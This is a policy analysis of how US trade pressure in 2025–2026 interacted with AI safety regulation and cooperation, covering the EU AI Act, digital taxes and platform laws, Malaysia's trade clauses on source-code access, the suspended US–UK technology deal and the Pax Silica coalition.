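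### Enforcement and the omnibus law

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a developer for ignoring the new duties. Its powers over new models began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The AI Office can now demand documents and information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide sales. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them against American companies.

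A week before the powers took effect, the EU postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses borrowers, but left the duties on frontier models unchanged. The delay came through the "omnibus", a law that amends several digital rules at once, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moves the start date for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

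Washington could claim some credit for the delay because it had asked for a pause 15 months earlier, but many others wanted one too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Poland proposed a pause at a meeting of EU ministers in June 2025 and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral joined an open letter calling for a two-year delay. Out-Law News reports that BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips were also involved. A trade group whose members include Apple, Meta and Google's parent company was also lobbying for a relaxed approach.

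The European companies had a practical reason to want a delay. They would mostly show compliance with the high-risk duties by following technical standards, but European standards bodies had not finished these, so companies could not easily redesign their products to meet them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in the summer of 2025 that the decision on a delay would depend partly on whether the standards were ready.

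The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, and it saw simpler digital rules as one way to do so. Critics at Corporate Europe Observatory called this a misguided obsession with competitiveness and deregulation, attributing the policy to European priorities rather than American orders.

Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported the Commission's initial response to the American letter, and on 4 July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period. The EU later delayed the duties that depended on unfinished standards but kept those that the American letter had mainly attacked. If US pressure had been the main cause, I would have expected the opposite. The late standards and the demands from European governments and companies are enough to explain the delay, although a wish for calmer relations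 with Washington may have made it easier to agree to.

### Heavier pressure on taxes and platform laws

The United States has pushed much harder against the EU's platform laws and its members' digital taxes than against the code of practice. In March 2025 USTR listed the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, as trade barriers. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that neither law was part of the negotiations, according to CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine*.

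The statement settled little because the two sides disagreed about which barriers were unjustified. In it, the EU specifically promises not to impose network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, but the statement does not mention the AI Act. Within days, Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, legislation or regulations. That wording could cover the AI Act, though he was complaining about digital rules in general.

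On 23 December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the State Department was barring five Europeans from the United States. It accused them of leading efforts to make American platforms censor Americans. Only one of the five, the former commissioner Thierry Breton, had held EU office. He had been responsible for the AI Act, but American officials singled him out for his role in the Digital Services Act. The other four ran organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. CSIS wrongly dates the bans to January 2026 and wrongly describes all five as EU officials involved in drafting the two platform laws.

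Trump made his next threat on 26 June 2026, a day after the EU gave final approval to its trade deal with the United States. He wrote that any country with a digital services tax on American companies would face a 100 percent tariff on all its goods, and that this tariff would override trade deals (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). Without IEEPA he could not impose such a tariff overnight, but the threat gave European governments reason to doubt that a signed deal would protect them.

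The following month, a group of American lawmakers urged Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into both platform laws, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission then fined Google under the Digital Markets Act over its search rankings and its restrictions on app developers directing customers to offers elsewhere. Trump responded by threatening new tariffs on the EU, Campbell (2026) reported on 24 July in *Trump Threatens EU With New Tariffs In Response To Google Fine*.

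In November the State Department warned the EU against a bloc-wide digital tax, which António Costa, the president of the European Council, had proposed to help fund the EU's next long-term budget. Business AM reports that the tax would apply to companies with revenue above €750 million worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe, including Amazon, Meta and Google. France, Italy, Spain and Denmark were in favour, Germany was open to the idea, and Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Malta were reluctant. An EU tax needs unanimous approval, so it could fail even without American pressure. The governments were discussing it when USTR proposed its overcapacity tariffs, which gave the reluctant governments another argument against the tax.

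Washington objected to the AI code in a letter and offered to send experts, but it answered digital taxes and platform laws with tariff threats and visa bans. One reason for the milder response may be that a digital tax or platform fine immediately costs an American company a known amount, while the code's safety chapter mostly requires tests and paperwork. Another may be that most of the companies affected by the chapter chose to sign it, leaving the administration with fewer businesses to defend.

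Before August 2026, the Commission could not fine American developers under the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so Washington had no fine to retaliate against. It can now impose such fines, and a penalty of 3 percent of worldwide sales would resemble the platform fines that Trump has already answered with threats. The Commission will have to consider the risk of retaliation before it penalises a developer for releasing a dangerous model or hiding an incident, even though no American official has publicly tied a tariff to the code.

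## Canada, South Korea and Malaysia: digital concessions and AI safety policy

The EU kept its platform laws out of its trade talks with Washington, helped by the size of its market. Canada, South Korea and Malaysia have less leverage, and since June 2025 each has made or promised concessions on digital rules. Canada and South Korea continued their AI safety work afterwards. Malaysia signed clauses that could hinder inspections of frontier models, although the agreement containing them has never entered into force.

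### Canada withdraws its tax

Canada was due to collect the first payments under a 3 percent digital services tax on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax on 27 June, and two days later the Canadian government announced that it would rescind the tax. Giardini (2025), in *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, lists Canada alongside India and Pakistan, which removed or suspended taxes on digital companies the same year. Giardini observes that governments that backed down on domestic policy got no deal in return.

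The tax was unrelated to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute kept working with the Network after the withdrawal. But this is weak evidence that AI safety policy can withstand American pressure, because the dispute was about money and the institute has no power over American companies.

Giardini also used a global database of digital policy changes to compare the eight months before and after Trump's memorandum of February 2025. The total fell only slightly, from 2,428 to 2,328, but changes in direct taxes fell by more than half and restrictions on moving data abroad fell by about a quarter. Giardini does not claim that American pressure caused this, and India had begun removing its taxes in 2024.

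The effect on AI rules was much smaller. Giardini's only example of a government changing its plans for a domestic AI law is Britain, which reportedly delayed its bill to align with the United States. So up to late 2025, governments seem to have conceded more readily on taxes than on AI, though they also had far fewer AI laws to give up.

### South Korea's platform bill and its AI law

South Korea made a promise about its laws instead of repealing one. The dispute began with the Online Platform Fairness Act, a bill that would regulate how platforms treat the merchants who sell through them, including contract terms and transparency. According to CSIS, the bill is much narrower than the EU's Digital Markets Act, and its backers spoke of "fairness" partly to avoid a confrontation with the United States. Washington still called it discriminatory. In May 2025, members of Congress reintroduced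 a bill that would authorise trade restrictions in response to such Korean rules. Trump attacked "Digital Markets Regulations" that August, shortly before South Korea's president visited him.

In November 2025 the United States and South Korea published a joint fact sheet on their trade deal. They committed to ensuring that American companies "are not discriminated against and do not face unnecessary barriers" under laws and policies on digital services, including platform regulations and the network usage fees that the EU had promised not to impose. South Korea also agreed to make it easier to send location data and personal data abroad. The fact sheet is not a treaty, and South Korea did not promise to withdraw the platform bill.

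The promise did not end US pressure. Giardini cites reports that USTR had signalled it would open trade investigations if South Korea went ahead with digital regulation. Digital Watch's *Digital rules dispute deepens as US administration avoids trade retaliation* reports that American officials paused or cancelled trade talks with South Korea, Britain and the EU while seeking the removal of digital taxes, privacy rules and platform laws. The officials called this a negotiating tactic rather than a step towards tariffs.

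South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, about two months after the fact sheet. It requires developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power to assess and reduce those models' risks. This makes it similar to the EU's rules on frontier models, and Washington could object to it under the fact sheet, because "laws and policies concerning digital services" could include an AI law. "Unnecessary barriers" is also a broader ground for complaint than discrimination, since a law that treats all developers alike could still be an unnecessary barrier.

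Neither CSIS nor Giardini names the AI Basic Act among the American complaints, although Giardini expected AI rules to come up in later trade deals. In a separate technology deal, the United States and South Korea agreed to keep their AI testing institutes working together. The Korean case suggests that a government can make concessions on platform rules and still bring a frontier safety law into force. The evidence would be stronger if South Korea had passed the law under pressure, but its parliament passed it in December 2024, before Trump took office, and the government only had to let it take effect on schedule.

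If USTR applies the 25 percent rate it holds in reserve to Korean goods, the cause is more likely to be Seoul's investment pledges than its AI law. *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that South Korea confirmed its first investment project, a gas-fired power plant in Texas, in September 2026, after Trump complained that it was moving too slowly.

### What Malaysia signed

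Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, describes its purpose as protecting exports and jobs by keeping access to the country's third-largest trading partner. Malaysia was to face an American tariff of 19 percent, and in return it accepted obligations on digital trade, labour, export controls and much else. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) contains four clauses that matter most for AI rules:

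- Malaysia may not impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact".
- It must refrain from "measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services or U.S. products distributed digitally". A footnote reads: "For greater certainty, Malaysia has the right to regulate in the public interest."
- It must consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests".
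- It may not make American companies hand over or give access to a technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business in Malaysia. A regulator can still demand source code for a specific investigation or inspection if it protects the code from disclosure.

The footnote probably clarifies the agreement rather than creating an exception to it, because that is how trade agreements usually use the phrase "for greater certainty." It would probably not excuse a measure that discriminated against American companies, but it would help Malaysia argue that an even-handed safety rule did not discriminate. CSIS could not tell whether the footnote gave Malaysia real freedom or only political cover.

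The United States has put similar clauses into signed agreements with Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala and Indonesia. According to CSIS, only Malaysia's agreement mentions a right to regulate, in a footnote, and the United States appears to have tightened its wording in later negotiations. But Cambodia's agreement, signed the same day as Malaysia's, has no such footnote and fewer exceptions to the ban on demanding source code, so Malaysia may simply have bargained harder.

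American technology companies hope these clauses will spread. Their trade association, CCIA, describes them in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) as a possible template for later commitments that could greatly expand the market for American digital services. It adds the qualification "if operationalized", which is sensible because none of the six agreements was in force when CSIS examined them earlier that year.

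Malaysia interprets its promises narrowly. Its 6 percent service tax on digital services raised 1.6 billion ringgit (about $387 million) in 2024. In an FAQ quoted by Giardini, the trade ministry says Malaysia has not agreed to abolish the tax and only has to apply it fairly. A government that interprets "discriminate" this way would also think it could regulate AI, provided it applied the same rule to everyone.

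### The agreement after the Supreme Court ruling

The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their domestic legal procedures. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* called it "a legally binding agreement" on the day of the signing, but Malaysia never completed those procedures. Two days after the US Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in February 2026, the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his government had signed the agreement but not ratified it, according to The Vibes' *Putrajaya adopts cautious stance after US court overturns Trump tariffs* (2026).

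In March, Johari went further, saying of the trade deal, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there," according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). An American official responded that the prime minister's office had not notified Washington of a withdrawal, according to The Diplomat's *Malaysia Has Not Informed US of Withdrawal From Trade Deal* (2026).

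A Griffith University analysis, *Malaysia and the United States*, supports the minister, arguing that the ruling removed the legal instrument on which the whole agreement rested. This describes the bargain fairly, because Malaysia made its promises in return for relief from a tariff that the president turned out to have no power to impose. It is less convincing as law, because a US court cannot cancel another country's international commitments and the digital clauses do not depend on IEEPA. The simpler reason Malaysia is not bound by those clauses is that the agreement never took effect.

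By November 2026 both governments were relying on the agreement anyway. USTR proposed an overcapacity tariff that would raise the rate on Malaysian goods to up to 18 percent, or up to 25 percent in some circumstances. Johari, who had declared the agreement void eight months earlier, cited its 19 percent rate as a ceiling. "We were the first to sign," he said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*. An economist quoted in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* noted that the agreement was still unratified.

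The American proposal makes the digital clauses matter again. According to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*, USTR would consider the 25 percent rate if it found the outcome of consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the reciprocal trade agreement unsatisfactory. That agreement contains digital clauses, whereas it is unclear whether the "existing commitments" in the European and Korean cases include digital ones. A higher rate imposed only because of an AI law could still be challenged in court, but a Malaysian minister considering such a law would have to weigh the risk of tariffs up to seven percentage points higher on most exports to the United States.

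Signing a deal seems to have helped Malaysia, though less than it hoped. Braumiller Group's *Proposed Section 301 Tariffs May Affect 15 Economies* (2026) lists the same rates, 18 and 25 percent, for Malaysia, Indonesia, Cambodia and Thailand. India and Vietnam, which have not concluded deals, face 25 and 35 percent. But Malaysia made binding promises and has not received a lower rate than Thailand, which had only a non-binding framework when CSIS examined the agreements.

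### Would an inspection pact breach the agreement?

Suppose the agreement had entered into force, and Malaysia then joined an international pact on frontier AI. Under the pact, inspectors must examine any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations before its developer may release it in a member country. The United States does not join. All but one of the developers with models above the threshold are American.

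| Clause | How it applies to the pact | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | The pact taxes nobody | No |
| Discrimination | The threshold is the same for everyone, but it catches mostly Americans | Probably not |
| Free transfer of data | Inspection does not stop data from crossing borders | No, unless developers have to keep data in Malaysia |
| Consultation before digital trade agreements | The pact is about safety, though it controls the sale of a digital product | Only if it counts as a digital trade agreement and Malaysia fails to consult |
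| Access to technology and source code | A company must allow an inspection before it can do business | Depends on what the inspectors see and who employs them |

Washington would probably invoke the discrimination clause first. The pact does not single out American companies, since the other developer has to undergo the same inspection. The United States would therefore have to argue that a neutral threshold discriminates in practice when nearly every developer above it is American. Giardini thinks obligations based on thresholds could count as discrimination. Discrimination was also central to the American case under the North American trade agreement against Canada's tax.

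Malaysia would have good answers. The computing power used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas the revenue thresholds in a digital tax mainly pick out large companies. The footnote on the right to regulate would help, because preventing a catastrophe is plainly in the public interest. The negotiators also banned taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact" but left those words out of the general ban on discriminatory measures. A lawyer could infer that the general ban covers only open discrimination, although "discriminate" on its own can also cover discrimination in fact. Malaysia would lose its case if it exempted a local developer or set the threshold just above a favoured company's model.

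The consultation clause is easier to satisfy. Even if an inspection pact counted as a digital trade agreement, Malaysia would have to consult Washington but would not need its consent. Another clause lets the United States end the agreement and restore its old tariff if Malaysia signs a bilateral free trade agreement or preferential economic agreement that threatens essential American interests, but an inspection pact is neither.

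The clause on access to technology is the most serious obstacle. If the inspectors only send questions to a model and study its answers, they get little more access than a paying customer, and Malaysia could argue that it has not demanded proprietary knowledge. But a thorough inspection might require the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or records of how the developer trained it, and a company would call both proprietary knowledge.

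The exception for regulators only partly solves the problem, because it covers only source code and algorithms expressed in source code. Source code consists of instructions written in a programming language, whereas weights are produced by training. Malaysia also cannot demand "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business, and the exception does not let a regulator demand it. The exception applies to a country's own regulators and courts, so inspectors from an international body might not qualify. It also requires an inspection to be "specific". Malaysia could argue that each examination of a particular model meets this requirement, but Washington could reply that a standing duty to inspect every large model does not.

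Other exceptions would help only in particular cases. Malaysia could demand access to software that runs critical infrastructure, or set its own conditions for models that the government buys. It could also act for "prudential reasons", but the agreement explains that term by referring to the soundness of financial firms and payment systems.

The pact would probably breach the trade agreement if international inspectors examined weights, but probably not if a Malaysian regulator tested models from the outside. This is a problem for anyone who wants a binding pact with serious verification, because testing from the outside reveals less about a model. The pact's funding for inspectors could also cause problems. The White House's *Joint Statement on United States-Malaysia Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) includes a promise by Malaysia not to make American social media platforms and cloud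 providers pay into a domestic fund, although Giardini did not find it in the agreement's main text.

The agreement's legal meaning might matter less than Washington's interpretation of it, because the agreement sets up no court or panel to settle disputes. A government that believes the other has broken a promise should consult it when practicable, but can then act under its own domestic law. The agreement also leaves the United States free to impose additional tariffs on what it considers unfair trade practices, so Malaysia could face higher tariffs even if it interprets every clause correctly.

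These clauses would not block a pact that the United States joined, because the two governments could agree to set them aside. They would mainly obstruct a pact among other countries that tried to inspect American models without US support. The agreement also requires Malaysia to align with all unilateral US export controls. The administration used such controls against two Anthropic models in 2026. Under these terms, Malaysia would have to enforce American limits on a dangerous model but could have difficulty enforcing its own.

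### Brazil keeps its bill

Brazil shows what a country may face if it does not make digital concessions. In September 2025, its government sent the Brazilian Congress a digital competition bill that would give large platforms duties similar to those in the EU's Digital Markets Act. The US House Judiciary Committee complained that the bill would mainly affect American companies. In early 2026, CSIS found that Brazil had not withdrawn the bill.

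By then USTR was also investigating Brazil under Section 301. CSIS presents the investigation as part of the response to the bill, but USTR had opened it on 15 July 2025, two months before the bill reached Congress. On 15 July 2026, USTR imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain Brazilian goods, citing digital trade and electronic payments, along with preferential tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation (USTR, 2026). Greer accused Brazil of punishing American technology companies that refused to censor political speech.

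On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed changes to these measures to get Brazil to resume negotiations. The changes include a 10 percent tariff on aircraft, which had been exempt, and a new duty of $0.44 or $0.60 per kilogram on some sugar. Brazil called the sugar duty unacceptable, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). USTR will hold a hearing on 14 January 2027.

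Brazil's digital rules account for only part of the high tariff it faces, and AI safety is not among the American complaints. It is hard to say how much lower the tariff would have been without the dispute over technology companies. The new sugar duty would also apply to every country's exports above the American import quota, so a dispute partly about Brazil's treatment of online platforms could cost producers elsewhere money.

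## Technology Prosperity Deals and Pax Silica

While the Trump administration was pressing allies over their digital rules, it offered some of them agreements on AI. In the autumn of 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, each of which includes joint work between CAISI and the partner's testing institute. In December it launched Pax Silica, a larger group meant to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Washington suspended the British deal over trade within three months of signing, which makes it the most direct test of whether a trade dispute can halt safety cooperation.

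### What the deals say about the testing institutes

The United States and Britain signed their deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* covers AI, nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. Under the last of its eight items on AI, the institutes CAISI and UK AISI are to work towards best practices in measurement and standards, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

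Japan's deal followed on 28 October. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) is similar but places more emphasis on getting businesses to use AI.

| Term | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the institutes' partnership | "Secure AI innovation" | AI innovation through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" |
| Shared work on measurement and standards | Yes | Yes |
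| What the institutes should understand better | The capabilities of the most advanced models | Advanced models and uses in particular sectors, to encourage adoption |
| Exchange of staff between institutes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Takes effect | Alongside "substantive progress" on a trade deal | On signature |
| Legally binding | No | No |
| Commits money | No | No |

The United States and South Korea issued theirs on 29 October (Office of the Federal Register, *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States*, 2025). It is also non-binding and links CAISI with the Korean institute for work on measurement and standards, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The two governments later agreed to set up a working group to carry it out (MLex, *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI,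 tech deal*).

The non-binding form is not unusual. Donovan, a former State Department official, told the American Institute of Physics that the Japanese and Korean memoranda had much in common with cooperation documents from earlier administrations, such as the statements on quantum technology that Trump's first administration and Biden's signed.

The British text mentions "safety" only in its section on nuclear energy, where the two governments support the highest standards of safety and non-proliferation. They also set targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site. The AI section has no targets or safety standards, and favours "pro-innovation" policy and American and British exports. The clause on the institutes allows tests of dangerous capabilities, since these are part of understanding the most advanced models, but doesn't require them.

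The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the British deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership, but the signed text refers only to "advancing" it. Japan accepted "refocusing" in its signed text. The word probably refers to CAISI's mandate of June 2025. British officials may have declined to accept the word, or the White House may have added it for an American audience.

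A few months after Lutnick told CAISI to guard against foreign regulation, all three deals still gave it a reason to keep working with foreign institutes. This is some evidence that the administration did not want to end this cooperation altogether.

### The trade condition in the British deal

The British memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement the two countries reached in May 2025. This is issue linkage, in which agreement on one subject depends on concessions on another. Britain therefore accepted from the start that Washington could hold back the AI work over a dispute about beef or taxes.

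Japan's memorandum contains no such condition. Neither text is legally binding, and either government can end its cooperation by giving notice. If the two sides can't agree on an end date, the cooperation is expected to stop after 180 days. The difference is therefore more political than legal, because an American official who wanted to stop working with Japan's institute over a trade dispute couldn't cite the memorandum as justification, as he could have with the British text.

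### The suspension of December 2025

By December the May agreement was progressing slowly. Talks on steel had stalled, although the two sides had just agreed the outline of a deal on medicines. The British government had also confirmed it would keep its digital services tax, which brings in about £800 million a year, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*.

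British officials confirmed on 16 December that the United States had paused the technology deal. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* relays a New York Times report that American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food. The Financial Times also mentioned rules on industrial goods. In May Britain had agreed to admit 13,000 tonnes of American beef a year without tariffs but had not promised to accept American food standards, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr.

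Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, wrote that day that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume (TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*). China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes the American statement, which cited the memorandum's section containing the trade condition. On that reading, the memorandum may never have taken effect, in which case Washington had broken no promise.

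British officials said the Americans were demanding concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). One official told City AM it was "hardball negotiating" and added, "We'll stand our ground." Ministers insisted they would not bargain away digital taxes or regulation.

None of the reported demands concerned frontier AI. Washington had no known objection to UK AISI's work, and three months earlier it had signed a text promising more cooperation with the institute. The administration was willing to hold up cooperation it wanted in order to win concessions on beef, taxes and online content, so a dislike of regulation can't fully explain why it put the AI work at risk.

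### Whether the institutes stopped working together

The suspension does not seem to have ended joint work between CAISI and UK AISI, though there may have been an unannounced pause. When a member of the House of Lords asked how the suspension affected collaboration on AI, the government replied on 2 January that it looked forward "to resuming work on this partnership", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave almost the same reply on 27 January to an MP who had asked whether the deal was suspended (Parallel Parliament). "Resuming work" could mean that all work had stopped or only that new projects were on hold.

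The institutes' publications are more informative. CAISI hosted the Network's San Diego meeting in early December, around the time Washington suspended the deal, and both institutes contributed to the consensus on testing that the members published in February. Officials could have finished most of that work before the suspension, so it proves little by itself.

The strongest evidence comes from July 2026, when the two institutes published joint tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They published within a week of the model's release, so they can't have been finishing an old project. By then a dispute over taxes and online safety had held up the technology deal for seven months.

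Two other items are weaker evidence. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper written with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers, but the institutes may have done that research before December. Both institutes also have testing agreements with Microsoft, but each could carry out its own without speaking to the other.

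The institutes could continue their partnership because it was older than the deal. They had run joint tests in 2024 without needing a trade agreement. UK AISI also has its own relations with American companies. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

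The suspension may still have harmed cooperation. The staff exchanges were the most valuable new item in the British clause, because people who have worked in each other's offices are more likely to trust each other with sensitive findings. There is no public sign that the exchanges took place. The joint work known to have continued was relatively easy to keep going, since both governments wanted to know what a Chinese model could do. It is less clear whether they kept sharing what they had learned about unreleased American models, and neither institute is likely to say so publicly.

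### A partial revival

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the two governments had tentatively restarted the deal. CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this. The British trade envoy, Varun Chandra, had agreed with Greer in Davos in January to resume the nuclear part, and British officials had begun talking to Kratsios about technology. But the parts on AI and quantum computing were stalled, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying the same report.

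If that is right, Washington first restarted the parts that had commercial projects attached. Testing AI models had no comparable business interest behind it. The companies involved in the commercial projects included the British energy firm Centrica, which planned to build American-designed reactors in the north of England, and Rolls-Royce, which had begun seeking an American licence for its small reactors.

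The memorandum also provides for a working group of ministers within six months of taking effect. In May 2026 an MP asked in a written question about progress in setting it up (UK Parliament, 2026). The two countries were due to sign agreements on fusion in London on 14 September, including a partnership between two laboratories that combines AI and supercomputing (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy*, 2026). The partnership uses AI as a tool for energy research and has no bearing on the risks of frontier models.

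The revival was still partial by late October. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, writes that efforts to settle the disputes over the tax and online safety remained stalled. Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, was willing to discuss the tax. Kirkwood cites reports that Burnham's government might give up the tax once a global system could replace it, but did not plan simply to scrap it. Campaigners were urging him not to trade it away.

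Companies had promised a combined £31 billion in investments linked to the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, but Kirkwood reports that they have abandoned some of them. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argues that the suspension exposed the weakness of a British strategy that tries to attract American investment while keeping control of regulation. That seems to describe Britain's position correctly, though the strategy has partly worked. More than ten months after the suspension, Britain still had its tax and its online safety law. The United States had received an offer to talk, which it might have received anyway after Trump's June threat of tariffs over digital taxes.

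### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a State Department project led by Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material for silicon chips. Officials from the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA (2026). The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven signatory states, probably including some that joined later. It describes the aim as building a coalition to compete with China over AI supply chains.

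The members of Pax Silica recognise in the *Pax Silica Declaration* that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity, but they focus mostly on the inputs to AI, such as minerals, energy, chips and computing power. Helberg justified starting a new group by saying that the G7 and G20 were badly suited to building networks for AI innovation. He also presented it as an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact and its emphasis on digital sovereignty, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

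Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and the EU joined Pax Silica in the week of its second summit, held in Washington in June 2026. CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing AI, chip supply chains* reports that the Commission confirmed the EU's membership on 25 June. Roberto Viola, who signed for the EU, runs the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the department responsible for supervising American developers under the AI Act also represented the EU in an American technology coalition.

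At the summit, 35 signatories endorsed a separate statement on AI opportunities (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026)). Their commitments included promoting regulation that favours innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). A signatory could still pass a frontier safety law, because almost every government says its regulation favours innovation. But Washington could cite the commitment when objecting to a signatory's law.

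Membership offered little protection from trade threats. Britain, which has a digital tax, was already a member when Trump made his June threat over such taxes on the second day of the summit.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence matters for AI safety because Canada has a testing institute and belongs to the Network. Bean still considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind.

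### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to A News, Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that they had done so.

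The signatories agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. On security, according to VOA, they will cooperate to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology and will protect the ports, power supplies, communications and computer networks that AI depends on.

These measures deal with threats to AI systems and their supplies rather than dangers from the models themselves. The signatories did not agree to test models, warn one another when a model behaves dangerously or limit what developers may build. The only clear overlap with frontier safety is theft, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Although nobody called it safety work, the working group on security would reduce a severe risk if it helped members protect model weights.

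The week after the signing, the United States planned talks with China on incident warnings and ways of testing advanced models. The declaration it signed with nine friendly governments covers neither subject. Testing may have been left out because allies already have the Network for that. But the Network doesn't handle incident warnings, and the declaration would have been an obvious place to start a warning system among allies.

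### Acting against economic coercion

The San Francisco signatories also called for coordinated action against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices". Ten days later USTR proposed its overcapacity tariffs, which would cover four of the nine partners: India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

American officials could argue that the tariffs implement the declaration, because USTR blames the overcapacity on what amount to "non-market policies". The four partners could reply that the higher rates held in reserve for Japan and South Korea, and the lower rate offered to Singapore, are economic coercion in the ordinary sense.

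The drafters almost certainly had China in mind. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country, but denied trying to isolate anyone. A Chinese spokeswoman responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive" groups, in VOA's paraphrase. The partners may see no contradiction in joining Washington against Chinese pressure while resisting American tariffs. China can cut off minerals their factories need, and for some governments that may be the greater danger.

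The tariffs still make the common position harder to defend. Suppose China restricted mineral exports to Japan in 2027 and the United States asked South Korea and India to respond together. Each would have to accept costs at the request of a government that was taxing its exports. They might still agree, because they have their own reasons to fear Chinese pressure, but they would have a stronger case for asking for tariff relief first.

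### What bundling has achieved so far

Combining AI cooperation with trade and investment can give governments a reason to take part. A country with no frontier developers may care little about testing models but a lot about access to chips. The package may also appeal to an American administration that would not put political effort into safety alone. The clauses on CAISI might never have been put to a president if officials had not included them in deals that also covered nuclear reactors and data centres.

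That argument is plausible, but these agreements provide little evidence for it. Britain, Japan and South Korea already had testing institutes and belonged to the Network, so the deals did not persuade them to start safety work. None of them accepted a new obligation on frontier models in return for an economic benefit. Pax Silica attracted more than 20 governments, but it required very little of them on safety.

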